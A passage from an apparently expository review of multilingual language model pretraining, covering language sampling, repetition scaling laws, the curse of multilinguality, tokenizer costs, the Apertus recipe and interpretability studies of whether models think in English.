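The value 0.3 comes from *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019), a study of models trained on a hundred languages. Higher values helped English and French, lower ones helped Swahili and Urdu, and 0.3 gave the best overall result. Many later projects adopted it, though the best value depends on how much text each language has and which languages the developer most wants to improve.

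Temperature sampling repeats a language's text too many times when there is very little of it. If the developer adds a fourth language with 10 million tokens, an α of 0.3 gives it 1.8% of the training tokens, or 18 billion, so the model trains on the same text about 1,800 times. Some developers therefore use UniMax, a method by Chung and colleagues that spreads training more evenly across languages but caps the number of passes over any one language's text.

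### How often a model can reread the same text

Researchers judge the effect of repetition mainly by a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it was not trained on. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters on limited amounts of English. Training for up to four passes over the same text reduced the loss almost as much as training on the same amount of new text. A model trained on 44 billion tokens for four passes had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens once. The benefit of further passes faded quickly after about 16.

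Their formula for the value of repeated text is

*D*′ = *U* + *U* *R*\* (1 − e<sup>−*R*/*R*\*</sup>)

*U* is the number of different tokens, *R* is the number of passes after the first, and *D*′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. The fitted constant *R*\* is about 15. In the example above, the smallest language has a *U* of 10 billion and an *R* of nearly 14, so *D*′ is about 100 billion. The model trains on 147 billion tokens of this language, counting repeats, and learns about as much as it would from 100 billion new ones. For the language with 10 million tokens, *D*′ can never exceed 160 million, however many passes the model makes. Even this limit is optimistic, because the formula leaves out overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else.

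Repeating text in a scarce language such as Swahili while adding new English text is different from repeating all the training data. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) studied the first case in more than 2,000 training runs, mostly using German, artificially limited to between 50 million and 1 billion tokens and mixed with unlimited English. French and Swahili gave similar results. The best number of passes over the scarce text rose with the length of training and reached 15 to 20. Sedova and colleagues contrast this with the usual advice to stop at four, but four is roughly the point after which repeated text becomes less useful than new text, while 15 to 20 is where further repetition starts to do harm.

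The 15 passes in the example are therefore reasonable, but they may be too many for a model a hundred times the size of the largest in the mixture experiments, which had 805 million parameters. Larger models overfit sooner, although they reached a lower loss than smaller ones before that happened.

The experiments also suggest setting a scarce language's share by the number of passes over its data instead of choosing an α in advance. With 50 million German tokens, the share of German needed for the best result was 9.5% for a model with 101 million parameters and 1.9% for one with 539 million. Both shares amount to about 20 passes over the German data, because the larger model trained on about five times as much text in total.

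Adding a well-resourced language may also help more than adjusting the training settings. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) compared the two approaches by adding English to a limited supply of Arabic text, and reached that conclusion with models of 150 million to 1.43 billion parameters.

Strict filtering can make repetition worse because it leaves less text to repeat. Sedova and colleagues tested this on English web pages ranked by quality. After 30 billion tokens, a model trained on a broad band of good pages had a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for one trained repeatedly on the top 1%. A developer with little text in a language should probably keep some mediocre pages if they are in the right language.

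Repeating a small collection of text during training helps a model learn common words and grammar, but the developer needs new text to teach it rare distinctions of meaning. For example, if a Swahili collection never uses *wali* (cooked rice) in a sentence about leftovers, training on it fifteen times will not expose the model to that use.

### The curse of multilinguality

A common objection to covering many languages is that each added language takes capacity from the others, which Conneau and colleagues named the "curse of multilinguality". They trained models of roughly 200 million parameters on between 7 and 100 languages, then tested whether the models could tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Going from 7 to 15 languages helped, especially in Swahili and Urdu, because the models could apply what they learned from related or larger languages. Beyond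 15, accuracy fell in all the languages tested. Average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

A wider model with more parameters did as well with 30 languages as the original had done with 7. An even wider model did not do as well with 100 languages, which Conneau and colleagues attribute partly to spreading a fixed list of 150,000 tokens over too many languages. Adding languages lowered English scores only slightly. On the same test in English, an English-only model scored 86.7% and a seven-language model 85.7%. Their largest model, with 550 million parameters and 100 languages, averaged 91.8 on a set of English tests, one point below the English-only model RoBERTa.

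Six years later, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found almost no curse. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, always including 40 billion tokens of English, and increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When the other languages kept their natural proportions, the loss in English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. With temperature sampling, it rose from 2.675 to 2.707, or 1.2%. They conclude that the number of languages does little harm in itself, and that the harm comes from limited model capacity and from giving too much weight to poor text in small languages.

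The result under natural proportions is less surprising given how little text the smallest languages have. In FineWeb2, the source of their text, the 400th language has between one and ten thousand documents. Adding it in its natural proportion hardly changes the training data, so it can hardly harm the other languages, but the model also learns very little of it. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model can learn a small language well with so little harm to the others.

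With 25 languages, Foroutan and colleagues' model scored 50% on English benchmarks under natural proportions and 43% under temperature sampling. This gap is hard to explain because both versions were trained on the same amount of English and had almost the same loss. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English benefits from extra German and French text, but one would expect that to lower the loss too.

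They also tested whether English harms the other languages. With a fixed budget of 100 billion tokens, performance in 30 languages declined only once English exceeded about 40% of the text. When the researchers kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English on top, even a 60% English share did no harm. The harm therefore came from reducing the amount of text in the other languages, rather than from English itself. The order in which the languages appeared during training did not affect the final results in languages other than English.

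### A formula for adding languages

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, tried to put a price on added languages. They ran 774 experiments on models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, with text in more than 400 languages, and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the size of a model and the amount of text it reads:

*L* = *L*<sub>∞</sub> + *A* *K*<sup>φ</sup> / *N*<sup>α</sup> + *B* *K*<sup>ψ</sup> / *D*<sup>β</sup>

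Here *K* is the number of languages, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in the language being tested. *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The other letters are constants estimated from the experiments, and this α is unrelated to the one in temperature sampling. The estimate for φ was 0.11, so a model needs more parameters as it covers more languages. The estimate for ψ was −0.04, so it needs slightly less text in each language.

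To serve four times as many languages without raising the loss in any of them, a developer would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. Each language would get about 32% less text than before. Training compute depends on parameters multiplied by tokens, so it would rise to about 3.8 times the original amount. This is slightly less than training four separate models of the original kind would take, but every user would have to run the larger model.

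Of the six languages that Longpre and colleagues compared in detail, English benefited least from training on many languages together. It needed the most extra computing power to match a model trained on it alone. English helps other languages more than they help it. It was among the five most useful partners for 19 of 30 languages, ahead of French (16) and Spanish (13). Languages also helped each other more if they shared a script, so part of the benefit probably comes from shared spellings and pieces of words rather than shared concepts.

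These studies reach different conclusions mainly because they gave English different amounts of text.

| Study | Parameters | Languages | English text as languages are added | Cost to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conneau and colleagues | About 200 to 550 million | 7 to 100 | Its share shrinks | About 1 point of accuracy against English-only models |
| Foroutan and colleagues | 3 billion | 25 to 400 | Stays at 40 billion tokens | Loss 0 to 1.2% higher |
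| Longpre and colleagues | 10 million to 8 billion | Up to more than 400 | Shrinks, with equal shares for all languages | More computing power for the same loss, with the largest penalty of six languages |

A developer who keeps the English text intact and adds small amounts of many other languages can expect results like those of Foroutan and colleagues. Serving every language equally well calls for a budget closer to the one in *ATLAS*. Model size also matters, because the curse was worst in the smallest models. All of these figures measure general performance, so they would barely change if a model stopped distinguishing *mchele* from *wali*.

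### What the 2026 studies add

A model can also gain capacity without becoming much slower. A mixture-of-experts model does this by storing several alternative versions of some of its layers, called experts, and using only one or a few of them for each token. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained models that use 93 to 590 million parameters per token, with up to 32 experts and up to 200 languages. They measured the loss in the same 12 languages throughout and compared models trained on equal amounts of text in each of them. Going from 12 to 200 languages raised the loss by 0.080 in ordinary models and by 0.014 in models with 32 experts, an increase 83% smaller. In three repeated runs at one model size, the increase was 84, 83 and 66% smaller, so the effect is real but its size is uncertain. Mixture-of-experts models need more memory, however.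 The largest one in the study used 1.15 billion parameters for each token but had to store 21 billion.

Averages also hid declines in individual languages. In one comparison, Dag and colleagues increased the number of languages from 50 to 200 and needed 1.92 times as much computing power to return the original 50 to their previous average loss. Even then, 32 of the 50 still had higher loss than before. Matching or improving on the original model in all 50 took 2.32 times the computing power. Both figures are well below the 3.8 times in *ATLAS* for the same fourfold expansion. This is partly because temperature sampling gave the 150 new languages smaller shares than the existing ones, while *ATLAS* assumes equal shares.

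Poor text may explain some of the declines in performance that researchers have blamed on limited model capacity. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of 13 languages by the data company DatologyAI, argues that many reported declines disappear once developers select and clean the text for each language separately. Text prepared this way improved results within a language by up to 16.9% over unselected text. The conclusion serves DatologyAI's commercial interest, but it agrees with what Foroutan and colleagues found about noisy text in small languages.

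Better data does not always help. *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026) examines models that rewrite informal spellings in standard form. On average, a language did best in a model trained on two or three languages. With 12 languages, performance dropped by about 40%, even though the total amount of training data grew with each added language. Spelling rules differ between languages, so a model can share less across languages in this task than in reasoning or general knowledge.

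The curse of multilinguality does not seem to follow from the way models represent meaning. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity of an embedding space needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. Going from 100 languages to 1,000 would require no more extra capacity than going from 10 to 100. The proof shows that such an efficient arrangement is possible, but training may not find it, and the same paper measured a decline in real models.

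Adding languages during post-training appears to do little harm. In *English is Not All You Need* (2026), adding languages to the training for mathematics and for calling other software either improved results or left them stable. The one clear exception was a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which got slightly worse at calling software after four or five languages.

The evidence suggests that limited capacity is a serious problem for small models but manageable for large ones. The controlled comparisons stop at 8 billion parameters, far below the size of the leading models, so any estimate of the effect on those models is an extrapolation.

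### Why some languages need more tokens

A tokenizer can put a language at a disadvantage before training starts. The most common method, byte-pair encoding, begins with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units in a sample of text into a new token, and repeats this until its list of tokens reaches a fixed length. If most of the sample is English, most of the merges will build English words.

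The table shows the starting point for the sentence "I drink water" in UTF-8, the standard encoding. A plain Latin letter takes one byte, a Cyrillic letter two, and a Korean, Hindi or Tamil character three. Vowel signs and spaces count as characters.

| Language | Sentence | Characters | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | I drink water | 13 | 13 |
| Swahili | Ninakunywa maji | 15 | 15 |
| Russian | Я пью воду | 10 | 18 |
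| Korean | 나는 물을 마신다 | 9 | 23 |
| Hindi | मैं पानी पीता हूँ | 17 | 45 |
| Tamil | நான் தண்ணீர் குடிக்கிறேன் | 25 | 71 |

A model that treats every byte as a token would need 13 tokens for the English sentence and 71 for the Tamil one. A tokenizer fitted to English would probably merge the bytes of "I", "drink" and "water" into one token each, for a total of three. If it had learned no Tamil merges, the Tamil sentence would still take 71 tokens, about 24 times as many. Tokenizers for multilingual models learn some Tamil, so the real ratio is far smaller, but *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026) notes that less common languages often still need far more tokens for the same output.

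Suppose a language needs three times as many tokens as English for the same text. Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token, so its speakers pay three times as much for the same answer, and they wait longer for it. A model can also process only a limited number of tokens at once. Apertus's limit is 65,536, so a document in this language can be only a third as long as one in English.

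The developer's own token counts also become misleading. In the temperature sampling example, the smallest language received 147 billion tokens of training. If that language takes three tokens to express what English expresses in one, this is equivalent to only 49 billion tokens of English content.

Quality can suffer because the model has to build words out of pieces that mean little by themselves. Conneau and colleagues increased the vocabulary of a model for 100 languages from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens, and kept the total parameter count constant by making the rest of the model narrower. Average accuracy still rose by 2.8%. But a vocabulary shared by many languages has less room for each one. When Longpre and colleagues trained models on a single language, those with a multilingual tokenizer did worse than those with a tokenizer made for that language.

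### Longer lists, fairer merges and bytes

The obvious remedy is a longer list of tokens, but each token adds parameters to the model. Apertus has about 131,000 tokens in its list, and its version with 8 billion parameters stores 4,096 parameters for each token at the input and another 4,096 at the output. These total 1.1 billion parameters, or 13% of the model. In the version with 70 billion parameters, the tokens take up about 3%, so a longer list uses a much smaller share of a large model than of a small one.

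*Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025), by some of the researchers behind Apertus, changes the order of the merges instead. At each step, the method finds the language whose text is currently cut into the most pieces and chooses the merge that shortens that language's text the most. Tamil would get merges early, even while some English pairs are still more frequent. To compare languages fairly, the method needs text with the same content in each of them, which is hard to get for small languages. Because the token list has a fixed length, each token that goes to Tamil still leaves one fewer for English.

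Byte-level models do not use a list of merged tokens, so they can read any script, and no language has to use a list made for another. However, as the table shows, they do not treat languages equally, because UTF-8 uses more bytes for some scripts than for others. Their sequences are also long, so the models are slow unless they group the bytes into larger units as they read.

Some experimental models read text as images, so they need no tokenizer. In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026), such models got worse at their original four languages when the researchers added other languages, even though the amount of text in those four stayed the same. A larger model recovered the loss. The tokenizer therefore can't be the only cause of the curse of multilinguality.

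### The Apertus recipe

Apertus, the open Swiss model mentioned earlier, is a useful example because its developers have published the data and code as well as the parameters. *Apertus* describes two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the tokens are not in English. The models use all their parameters for every token, so they have no experts to reduce competition between languages. Post-training covered 149 languages, including Romansh, a minority language of Switzerland.

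The developers used Mistral-Nemo's existing tokenizer instead of making their own. Foroutan and colleagues used the same one and admit that it may hold back low-resource languages. They considered a tokenizer for more than 1,800 languages impractical because it would need a much longer list of tokens and much more memory.

Apertus also uses a training method called Goldfish, a useful safeguard when text is scarce. It leaves some tokens out of the scoring so that the model can't learn passages word for word. The developers report that this prevented the model from reproducing its training text even after training on the same passage 128 times. This protects the owners of the text, but repeated text still gives the model no new material to learn from.

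With this recipe, one team trained a usable model on text in more than 1,800 languages. Its developers say Apertus is the strongest fully open model of its size on multilingual benchmarks. But those benchmarks cover only 94 languages, about 5% of the total, and provide no evidence about the rest. They also don't show how much performance the model lost by covering so many languages, because that would require a comparison with the same model trained on fewer.

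Outside tests don't settle whether covering so many languages weakened Apertus. It did worse than many open-weight models on the local exam questions that Romanou and colleagues collected. Its breadth is one possible reason, but Apertus also differs from those models in many other ways, such as leaving the text of website owners who object to AI training out of its training data. A shortage of capacity is unlikely to be the main problem, since the larger version did hardly better than the smaller one.

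Apertus may at least depend less on English internally. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) found weaker signs of English midway through its processing than in Llama 2, an older model trained mostly on English, although different methods of detecting these signs gave conflicting results.

### Selecting text for its vocabulary

Sampling decides how much text each language gets, but a developer can also choose *which* text to use within a language. Estève, Servan and colleagues (2026), in *A Diversity Diet for a Healthier Model*, tested whether a small French collection with a rich vocabulary could replace a much larger one. They measured vocabulary by entropy:

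*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>i</sub> log *p*<sub>i</sub>

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the share of the text taken up by word *i*. Entropy is low when a few words make up most of the text and high when many words occur about equally often. A program started with about 100 million words chosen at random from a collection of 2.4 billion, then searched the remaining sentences for ones that would raise the entropy. Each time it had found a set number of them, it added the best one.

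Estève and colleagues used the selected text to train 200-million-parameter versions of ModernBERT, a type of model that analyses text but does not generate it. For comparison, they trained other versions on random selections of about the same size. After further training on six tasks, models trained on only 150 million words did about as well as one trained on all 2.4 billion. This was also true of the models trained on random selections, so diversity does not explain why the training text could be cut by 94%.

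Diversity made a difference only when the researchers froze the main model and trained a small addition on top, a setup that tests what the model had already learned. Even then, they report marked gains on only two of the six tasks, both of which involve labelling words in travel enquiries. The scores on the harder of the two were:

| Size of the selection | Chosen at random | Chosen for diversity |
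|---|---|---|
| About 150 million words | 51.9 | 61.5 |
| About 240 million words | 59.7 | 61.7 |
| About 400 million words | 60.3 | 59.1 |

The advantage fell from nearly 10 points with the smallest selection to nothing by 400 million words. The full collection gave a score of 58.9, so beyond a certain point more text did not help with this task.

Selecting text this way is most practical in languages like French, which have plenty of text to discard, and the developer could spend the time saved on smaller languages. In a language with only a few million words of text, the developer will usually want to keep everything. Entropy is also a crude guide to concepts, because it rises when a sentence contains a surname or a spelling mistake as well as when it contains an uncommon word for a feeling or a dish. To find text that teaches the difference between *mchele* and *wali*, a developer would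 do better to search for sentences that use those words.

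## Checking whether added languages add concepts

A model trained on added Swahili text may represent *mchele* (uncooked rice) and *wali* (cooked rice) as two concepts, or it may have learned only two more labels for the English concept "rice". Concept tests like the birthday greetings can show that a model uses the wrong word, but not whether it lacks the distinction or merely fails to express it. Researchers have therefore examined the numbers a model computes between reading a prompt and writing an answer. Much of this work tests the English-pivot hypothesis, which holds that a multilingual model turns its input into something like English, processes it in that form, and turns the result back into the user's language.

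### Reading words off the intermediate layers

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each token starts as a list of numbers, and every layer adjusts that list using the lists of earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model scores the result against a stored list for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The lists have the same length at every layer, so a researcher can use a technique called the logit lens, which applies this last step early, for example after layer 40 of 80, to see which token the model would produce if it stopped there.

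In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. They showed the model four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word to translate, such as *fleur*. The last layer gave the correct answer, 花, but several earlier layers gave the English word "flower". The same happened when the model filled in a missing word in a Chinese text, which involves no translation. In the largest version of Llama 2, the logit lens showed no sensible word in the first 40 layers. The English version of the right answer dominated in layers 41 to 70, and the Chinese word dominated in the last ten.

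Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. This is a more cautious conclusion than translation through English, which the results appear to show. They measured how far each intermediate state points in directions that affect the choice of the next word. On a scale where a typical token scores 100%, the states scored about 20% until layer 70. The rest of the state may hold context or shades of meaning that the logit lens can't detect.

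A state that the logit lens decodes as "rice" could still encode that the rice is uncooked. The experiment could not have detected this, because it used only Chinese words with a one-token English equivalent, which excluded words with no single-word English equivalent. The tokenizer may also explain part of the detour through English, which seemed weaker in languages with more whole-word tokens.

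### Different probes, different answers

Later studies have often supported the English-pivot hypothesis. *LinguaMap* (2026) lists several, including work by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) on processing steps that many languages share, often with English as the default. But in September 2026, Bayazit and colleagues found that support for the hypothesis depends on the method used to read a model's internal states. They applied three such methods, called probes, to the same states in models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

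The first probe, the logit lens, reads words from the model's intermediate layers. The second, the tuned lens, does the same after applying a correction to each layer, trained to make the reading match the model's final output. The third does not use words. It learns which region the internal states occupy for text in each language, then calculates which region a new state fits best. When the models answered exam questions in languages other than English, the logit lens detected much more English in the later layers than the other two probes did. In two models whose developers have released versions from different stages of training, the word-based and region-based probes seldom agreed on the dominant language at any stage.

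Each probe has its own bias. The tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final answer, so if that answer is in Turkish, it may hide an intermediate English stage, which is why Wendler and colleagues avoided it. The region-based probe may respond to a language's script or tokens as well as to meaning. Bayazit and colleagues can't say which probe is right, because nobody has an independent record of the language a model is "using" internally.

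In translation between two languages other than English, the English signal was strong in Llama 2, weaker in Aya 23 and weaker still in Apertus. This fits the idea that more balanced training text reduces the bias towards English, though the three models also differ in tokenizer, design and total amount of text. Post-training made little difference to the signal.

### Moving a concept from one prompt to another

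Probes show what information a researcher can read from a model's internal state, but not how the model uses that information. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) studied how the model uses it in *Separating Tongue from Thought* with activation patching, which means copying an internal state from one run of a model into another and checking how the output changes.

The researchers had Llama 2 translate "book" from German to Italian in one run and "lemon" from French to Chinese in another. They then copied the state of the last token from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. When they copied from the early layers, the model still produced the Chinese for "lemon". Copying from layers 12 to 16 produced *limone*, the Italian for "lemon", and copying from later layers produced *libro*, the Italian for "book". The model therefore determines the output language before the concept,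 and a researcher can change the language without changing the concept.

This still left two possibilities. The model might have a shared concept space, in which it represents a meaning in much the same way whatever the language. Or it might keep a separate version of each concept for each language. To tell them apart, Dumas and colleagues averaged the states for one concept over several languages. If a state is the sum of a concept part *c* and a language part *l*<sub>i</sub>, the average over *k* languages is

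(1/*k*) Σ (*c* + *l*<sub>i</sub>) = *c* + (1/*k*) Σ *l*<sub>i</sub>

Averaging across languages preserves a concept that the languages share, but should make it less distinct if each language has its own version. Inserting the average into the French-to-Chinese prompt raised the probability of the right Chinese word. Models from other developers gave similar results, and Llama 2 could also write a definition of a concept from the concept's averaged state.

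This is strong evidence for a shared space, at least for words like "book" and "lemon". A shared space also need not be an English one, since the three models Zada and colleagues studied each learned from a single language and still developed partly similar arrangements. But the test favors what languages have in common. If only one of the languages makes a distinction, averaging weakens it, and the translation may still count as correct. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test language-specific concepts such as German *Waldeinsamkeit*, the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature.

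### What averaging removes

*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) repeated the averaging test on 26 versions of EuroLLM saved during training. EuroLLM has 1.7 billion parameters and was trained mainly on European languages. The shared space appeared early in training and then became more refined. When the output was Chinese or Russian, states averaged over languages other than English worked at least as well as English states, so the model does not seem to need English as an intermediate step.

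The researchers also read the answers instead of only counting exact matches, and found that some apparent gains did not come from better translation. French *avocat* means both "avocado" and "lawyer". On its own, the model translated it as "avocado", but with the averaged state it wrote "attorney", the expected answer. Spanish *mañana* changed from "morning" to "tomorrow". Körner and colleagues explain that averaging removes the double meaning a word has in one language and keeps the main sense that the languages share. When the model missed the target, it more often chose a word that was too general, such as "drink" for "liquor", than one that was too specific. Translating *mchele* as "rice" is the same kind of error.

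How well a language connected to the shared space depended on its share of the training text, which was about 6% for French and 1% for Estonian. Translation in languages with smaller shares improved during the last tenth of training, when the developers added texts that each came with translations in several languages. Körner and colleagues attribute the improvement to these texts, but the developers also cut the English share from 50% to 32.5% and used far more high-quality text in that period, so the cause is uncertain.

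Hsieh and Lian (2026), in *Language Unalignability*, argue that some concepts can't pass between languages without loss, however good the model. They treat a word as a cloud of points, one for each time someone uses it. A translation is faithful only if the two words' clouds have the same centre and uses that are close together in one language stay close together in the other. Mandarin *xīnkǔ le* acknowledges someone's hard work, and its force depends on the speakers' relative status and on who owes whom. A model that always translates it as "good job" may get the centre about right but lose those differences. Hsieh and Lian expect the same problem with honorifics (forms that mark respect) and with grammatical markers of how a speaker knows something.

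The distinction explains why a test based on averages can miss a loss of meaning. The claim that more data can't solve the problem has less support. It rests partly on a test in which translation quality varied about as much with language family as with the amount of data. But that test used ten sentences per language, and language families also differ in how much data they have. Hsieh and Lian concede that their evidence doesn't settle the matter.

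In a case study of Yami, an Austronesian language of Taiwan, the internal states of nine models grouped Yami with related and other low-resource languages. But switching off the parts of the models that seemed specific to a language had no clear advantage over switching off random parts. Researchers may therefore see a pattern inside a model without being able to use it to control the model.

### Signs that distinctions survive

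If a model mapped every language onto English, words with no English equivalent should be as close to some English word as other words are. Jung and colleagues found that Korean emotion words with no English equivalent were farther away, which is evidence against the model mapping Korean completely onto English. However, they measured the first layer and the last few layers, while the English-pivot hypothesis is about the middle ones.

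In October 2026, Wang, Qin and Liu (2026), in *Where Meanings Converge and Diverge*, looked for differences across 81 languages in two older models, multilingual BERT and XLM-R. For each language, they calculated how similar the model's states were for every pair of 196 basic concepts, such as body parts, colours and animals. They then compared the rankings of these similarities between languages *i* and *j*:

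*d*<sub>ij</sub> = 1 − ρ<sub>ij</sub>

Here ρ is the rank correlation, so *d* is 0 if the two languages order the pairs identically and 1 if their orders are unrelated. The average *d* was 0.91 in multilingual BERT and 0.93 in XLM-R, so the average correlations were 0.09 and 0.07. If the models had represented every word as its English equivalent, the correlations would have been close to 1.

Much of this difference may come from gaps in what the models learned, though. The models processed each word in isolation, and their states are unreliable for languages that were rare in their training data. Wang and colleagues had to drop Javanese because more than half of its words had identical states. Languages also differed more when their word forms were less alike, possibly in part because the models produce similar states for similar spellings.

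The choice of model and measure also affects which concepts seem to be shared. Wang and colleagues compared the relations between concepts and found the least agreement on nature and motion, and the most on a group that includes colours, numbers, time and tools. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) instead measures how closely the versions of one concept in different languages match, using a translation model for about 200 languages. It finds natural phenomena among the best-matched concepts, at 0.72, compared with 0.45 for pronouns and pointing words such as "this".

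Changing how much a model shares between languages shows the drawbacks of sharing more directly. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, did this to a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, using four methods that bring languages closer together inside a model. They tested the model in six languages on general exam questions and on questions about everyday life whose answers depend on the country. They removed the country's name from the second set, so the model had to infer the country from the language. All four methods raised the average exam score, by 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points, and lowered the average score on local questions, by as much as 3.4 points.

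Shared facts were easiest to influence in the middle layers and local answers in later ones. Adjusting the two sets of layers separately gave a better balance but did not remove the trade-off. Three of the four methods also trained the model on conversations machine-translated from English, which could by itself have made the answers more American. The fourth only shifted the model's states towards English, without this training, and changed the exam scores least. The test also covers local facts, such as emergency phone numbers, which a model can get wrong without lacking a concept.

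### Forty matched models

The models described so far differ in many ways, so none of these studies can show what one added language contributes. To isolate that contribution, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (*Double Trouble*, August 2026) trained 40 models of 310 million parameters with the same design, tokenizer and training settings. They trained some on only one language and others on English plus one of Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German. They then tested whether the second language had changed how the model represents *English* concepts.

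Two models trained separately can store the same relations in different coordinates, just as two maps of a city can have different orientations. The researchers therefore used 3,000 common English words to find the rotation that best aligned each pair of models. Rotating a model doesn't change the distances within it, so it can't create or hide a difference in how concepts are related within it.

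Next, they took 1,000 English terms that they had not used for the alignment, from areas such as family, food, religion and law. They located each term along 50 contrasts, such as red versus white or individualism versus collectivism. For each contrast, the disagreement between models A and B is

*D* = (1/1000) Σ<sub>w</sub> | *p*<sub>A</sub>(*w*) − *p*<sub>B</sub>(*w*) |

where *p*<sub>A</sub>(*w*) is the position of term *w* along the contrast in model A. Suppose "wedding dress" is at 5 on the red–white line in an English-only model and at 3 in a model that also learned Chinese. That term adds 2 to the sum, whichever way it moved.

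Two English-only models also disagree if they start from different random seeds. The researchers subtracted this disagreement, so a result above zero means the bilingual model differs from the English-only one more than two English-only models differ from each other.

A bilingual model trained on as much English as an English-only model has also had more training in total. The researchers therefore matched either the amount of English or the total amount of training, and ran each comparison with the same English documents and with different ones. Every bilingual model trained on about 49 million tokens of English and 49 million of the other language. The table gives the median over the eight languages, and its last column shows that median as a share of the ordinary disagreement.

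| What the two models had in common | English tokens in the English-only model | English documents | Median extra disagreement | Ordinary disagreement between seeds | Extra as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | 49 million | Same | 0.16 | 2.26 | 7% |
| Amount of English | 49 million | Different | 0.18 | 2.26 | 8% |
| Total training | 98 million | Same | 0.53 | 3.20 | 17% |
| Total training | 98 million | Different | 0.32 | 3.20 | 10% |

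The difference was above zero in all 32 combinations of language and comparison. On average, it was largest in the middle layers, and it was already present in the first saved version of the models. It remained when the researchers used a more flexible alignment than a rotation.

However, the effect is small compared with ordinary variation. In the first two comparisons, disagreements between paired English-only models have a standard deviation of 0.18, about as large as the effect, and each estimate of this variation uses only three pairs. Each bilingual model comes from a single seed, and the 32 results are not independent because they reuse the same models.

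No comparison matches the two models on both the amount of English and the total training. Ordinary disagreement rises from 2.26 to 3.20 as training doubles, so some of the excess in the first two rows may come from the bilingual model's longer training. In the last two rows, the English-only model was trained on twice as much English as the bilingual one. The experiment makes it likely that a second language changes how a small model represents English concepts, but the size of the change is uncertain.

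### Cultural content or different text

A second language can change a model's representations without adding concepts. If the model had learned cultural associations from that language, its representation of "wedding dress" should move more than that of "knee". Mukherjee and colleagues checked this with 100 common physical terms, including body parts. On average, the physical terms moved 0.483 beyond the seed variation and the cultural terms 0.386. They conclude that the second language changes the model's representations in general, not only those of cultural concepts.

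Physical words can differ in meaning across languages too, as Thompson and colleagues found for "branch" and "feather", so the control doesn't rule out that the shifts reflect differences in meaning. But it removes the main reason for calling the shifts cultural.

The models may also differ because of the kind of text they were trained on rather than the language. The text comes from a collection for models trained on about as much language as a child encounters, and it combines conversations, children's books, educational material, simple news and subtitles. The proportions depend on what was available in each language, so one may have more film subtitles and another more textbooks. Mukherjee and colleagues mention this variation and warn against comparing the size of the effect between languages.

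The list of cultural terms is also uneven. It includes ordinary words such as "bamboo" and "espresso", and combinations such as "extended mother" and "public democracy", which hardly count as concepts in any language. The same term could move in opposite directions depending on the second language, with no clear relation to script or language family.

Two additions would make the experiment a better test of concepts. The first is to train models whose second-language text is all translated from English. If these models showed the same shifts, the shifts could not come from anything that speakers of the language wrote themselves. The second is to use speakers' judgments to predict in advance which way each term should move. Random disturbance could move "wedding dress" towards red in the Chinese model, but it would be unlikely to match a long list of such predictions.

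The study also didn't test what the models write. A developer could do that by training one model with Swahili and one without, then testing both in English on the concepts of raw and cooked rice. If the first model did better, Swahili would have added something that the model can use. Such a test would probably need larger models, because one with 310 million parameters and 98 million tokens of training can't answer written questions well.

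### Reasoning in one language and answering in another

Adding languages to a model might also make its answers more varied. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, tested this with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They asked each question in English and started the model's reasoning with a short phrase in another language, which led the model to continue in that language. They then started the final answer with an English phrase, so they could compare English answers that followed reasoning in 15 languages.

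The main test, NoveltyBench, has 100 open-ended questions. For each question, the researchers collected 15 answers, and another model grouped those that were essentially the same. The score is the number of groups divided by the number of answers, so a model that gave five different answers in 15 attempts would score 33%. The last column shows the result when the model reasoned in a different language before each of the 15 answers.

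| Model | English | Chinese | Norwegian | Average of 14 languages other than English | All 15 languages mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.6% | 29.0% | 39.7% | 36.0% | 43.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 26.2% | 28.8% | 34.6% | 31.5% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.0% | 37.8% | 40.2% | 40.3% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek-14B | 38.3% | 41.3% | 52.4% | 46.0% | 52.1% |

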